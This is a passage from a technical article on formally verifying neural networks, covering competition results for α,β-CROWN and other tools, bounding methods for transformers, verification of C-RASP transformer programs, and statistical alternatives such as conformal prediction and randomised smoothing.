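| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Only 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, so complete verification works for most of these images. But the training that makes this possible lowers accuracy. The networks that Kaulen trained for the largest radius classify 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with more than 95% for ordinary networks.

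The table partly supports the claim that verifiers slow down with size. At a radius of 2 steps, the wide network has more than twice as many timeouts as the standard one, but at 8 steps width makes no difference. Training for a large radius seems to leave so few undecided ReLUs that the extra units hardly matter.

The timeouts can also make it unclear which network is better. At 2 steps, the standard network has higher certified accuracy than the wide one. But if all the images that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

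Kaulen then chose 60 questions about these networks for the competition, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes per question, α,β-CROWN answered 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck answered 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples and no proofs.

### How far verification of transformers has come

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they classify small colour photos with about 60% accuracy. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is easier to bound because it uses fixed numbers once training ends. Every colour value can change by up to 1/255. The designers also left out images for which they found a counterexample or CROWN-style bounds already proved robustness. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 125 of the remaining 200 images, and the next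 two tools proved it for 83 and 67.

The photo classifiers with 100 classes allow a rough comparison, since they have the same number of inputs as the transformers and the same time limit. In 2025, α,β-CROWN answered 129 of 200 questions about them. That is almost the same share as for the transformers, although the classifiers have more than 30 times as many weights. Attention may not fully explain why the much smaller transformers are about as hard to verify, because the training and the selection of images also differ.

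α,β-CROWN handles softmax and products with a component called GenBaB, which extends branch and bound from ReLUs to general non-linear functions. GenBaB splits a function's input range into smaller intervals and computes new bounds on each. For example, a chord that bounds exp(z) from above for z between −1 and 1 is too high by 0.54 at z = 0. After a split at 0, each half has its own chord, and the errors at the two midpoints are 0.08 and 0.21.

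As with products, splitting never removes the error completely. If a transformer's worst output lies exactly on the border of the forbidden region, the search may therefore never end.

A better bound can avoid some of these splits. The method that Liu and colleagues published in May 2026 bounds a product xy with a weighted average of two planes above it, p₁ and p₂. The weights come from a ReLU, because the lower of the two planes at each point equals

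p₁ − ReLU(p₁ − p₂)

Verifiers already have adjustable linear bounds for ReLUs. Replacing this one with its lower line α(p₁ − p₂), for any α between 0 and 1, gives the weighted average. For x and y between −0.1 and 0.1, the planes are

p₁ = 0.1x − 0.1y + 0.01 and p₂ = −0.1x + 0.1y + 0.01

At the corner x = 0.1, y = −0.1, the product is −0.01, p₁ is 0.03 and p₂ is exact. At the opposite corner, p₁ is exact and p₂ is 0.03. With α = ½ the bound is 0.01 everywhere, which at these corners is tighter than the worse plane but looser than the better one. Liu and colleagues tried a simple rule that picks one of the two planes and an optimiser that adjusts every α until the proof succeeds.

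They tested ten text classifiers with 140 tasks each, in which one word's vector could move. The largest standard models have six layers, vectors of 512 entries and about 9.4 million weights, excluding the word vectors. The other models include TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained language model with four layers. Compared with the method of Shi and colleagues, the optimiser increased TinyBERT's certified radius by a factor of up to about 2.7. For the six-layer models, the factor reached 3.6 with the optimiser and 1.8 with the simple rule. These results measure how large a change the method can certify, not the share of sentences it can verify at a fixed radius, so they aren't directly comparable with the competition results.

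The competition's sentence classifiers show how far verifiers still are from verifying a language model. A transformer first turns each sentence into a vector, and a network with 128 ReLUs then classifies it. One classifier recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 verification problems for these classifiers, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the small classifier, for all vectors in a box around those of the original sentence and some generated paraphrases. If another paraphrase produces a vector outside the box, the proof doesn't apply to it.

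Deployed language models are much larger than the networks in these tests. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, has 671 billion weights, almost nine million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition. That transformer cuts each image into at most 16 patches, so a head computes a few hundred scores, whereas a head processing a text of 100,000 tokens can compute billions. No published result comes close to proving robustness for a model of this size.

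### Verifying a program instead of the weights

Verifiers can also describe what a transformer computes with a short program and verify the program instead. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does this for C-RASP, a small language whose programs can count how often a condition has held so far in a text. Earlier work links C-RASP closely to what transformers can learn from short texts and then apply to longer ones.

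The main example is a program that checks whether brackets match. It counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks a violation wherever there are more closing than opening brackets. It accepts a text if there are no violations and the final counts are equal. It rejects []][ because the third position is a violation, even though the final counts are equal.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and pass them to an existing model checker, Kind2, which can prove properties for texts of every length without running the program on any of them. For example, it can prove that no text of odd length passes the bracket test. The two counts add up to the number of brackets read so far, which is true at the first position and stays true with each new one. A text that passes must end with equal counts, so its length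 must be even.

The tool can also check whether two programs accept the same texts, or whether one accepts every text the other accepts. Each benchmark took at most 300 seconds, including the time to find a program from examples of accepted and rejected texts. Since the emptiness problem for C-RASP is undecidable, the model checker can't succeed on every program.

The guarantee holds only for the program, because a trained transformer that agrees with it on all the examples may still differ from it on another text. To transfer the proof, one would have to show that the two always agree, which is itself a verification problem about the transformer.

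### Cheaper guarantees

A verifier that computes bounds without splitting takes polynomial time and still gives proofs when it succeeds. If its bounds are too loose, the question stays open. In 2026, SuperSimple answered 1,551 questions, almost half of the main track, but only 544 of its answers were proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

Verifiers can use statistical methods to estimate how likely a bad output is when the input is random. In conformal prediction, for example, the verifier runs the network on 999 random inputs and records the largest output. A new input drawn from the same distribution then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a larger one. This bound holds for networks of any size or architecture, including transformers, but it doesn't cover inputs chosen by an attacker. In the networks built from 3SAT formulas, the only bad inputs are isolated points made of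 zeros and ones, so a random input with values between 0 and 1 will almost never be bad, even if the network is unsafe.

This weakness has shown up in the competition. SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and then searches near the most extreme outputs, declares a network safe if it can't find a bad output. In 2025 the organisers credited it with 795 proofs on the sentence classifiers when they required exact counterexamples. When they allowed a rounding error of one millionth, more counterexamples from other tools counted, and only 413 of these answers stood. On the 3SAT networks, where the correct answers are known in advance, SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers.

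Another tool, NNV, reported 190 of the 200 photo questions as safe in 2025, and 19 of these answers were wrong under the same tolerance. NNV has a mode based on conformal prediction, but Kaulen and colleagues don't state which mode produced these answers.

Randomised smoothing combines sampling with a guarantee against deliberate changes to the input. It replaces the classifier with one that runs the original on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, no change of Euclidean length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this limit is about 1.16. Since sampling can only estimate p, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier,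 which needs many runs for each decision and may be less accurate than the original.

Even a complete verifier can give a wrong answer if its code has a bug or ignores rounding. A 2025 benchmark tested for this with 50 questions about a simple feed-forward network, each with a counterexample that standard attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for all 50, but NeuralSAT wrongly answered "safe" to 12 and CORA to 18. Because of rounding, some inputs also break a property on one machine but not on another. Ladner and colleagues therefore let a counterexample refute another tool's proof only if it meets the conditions exactly on a fixed reference system. In the longer term, they want any tool that declares a network safe to supply a proof that an independent program can check.
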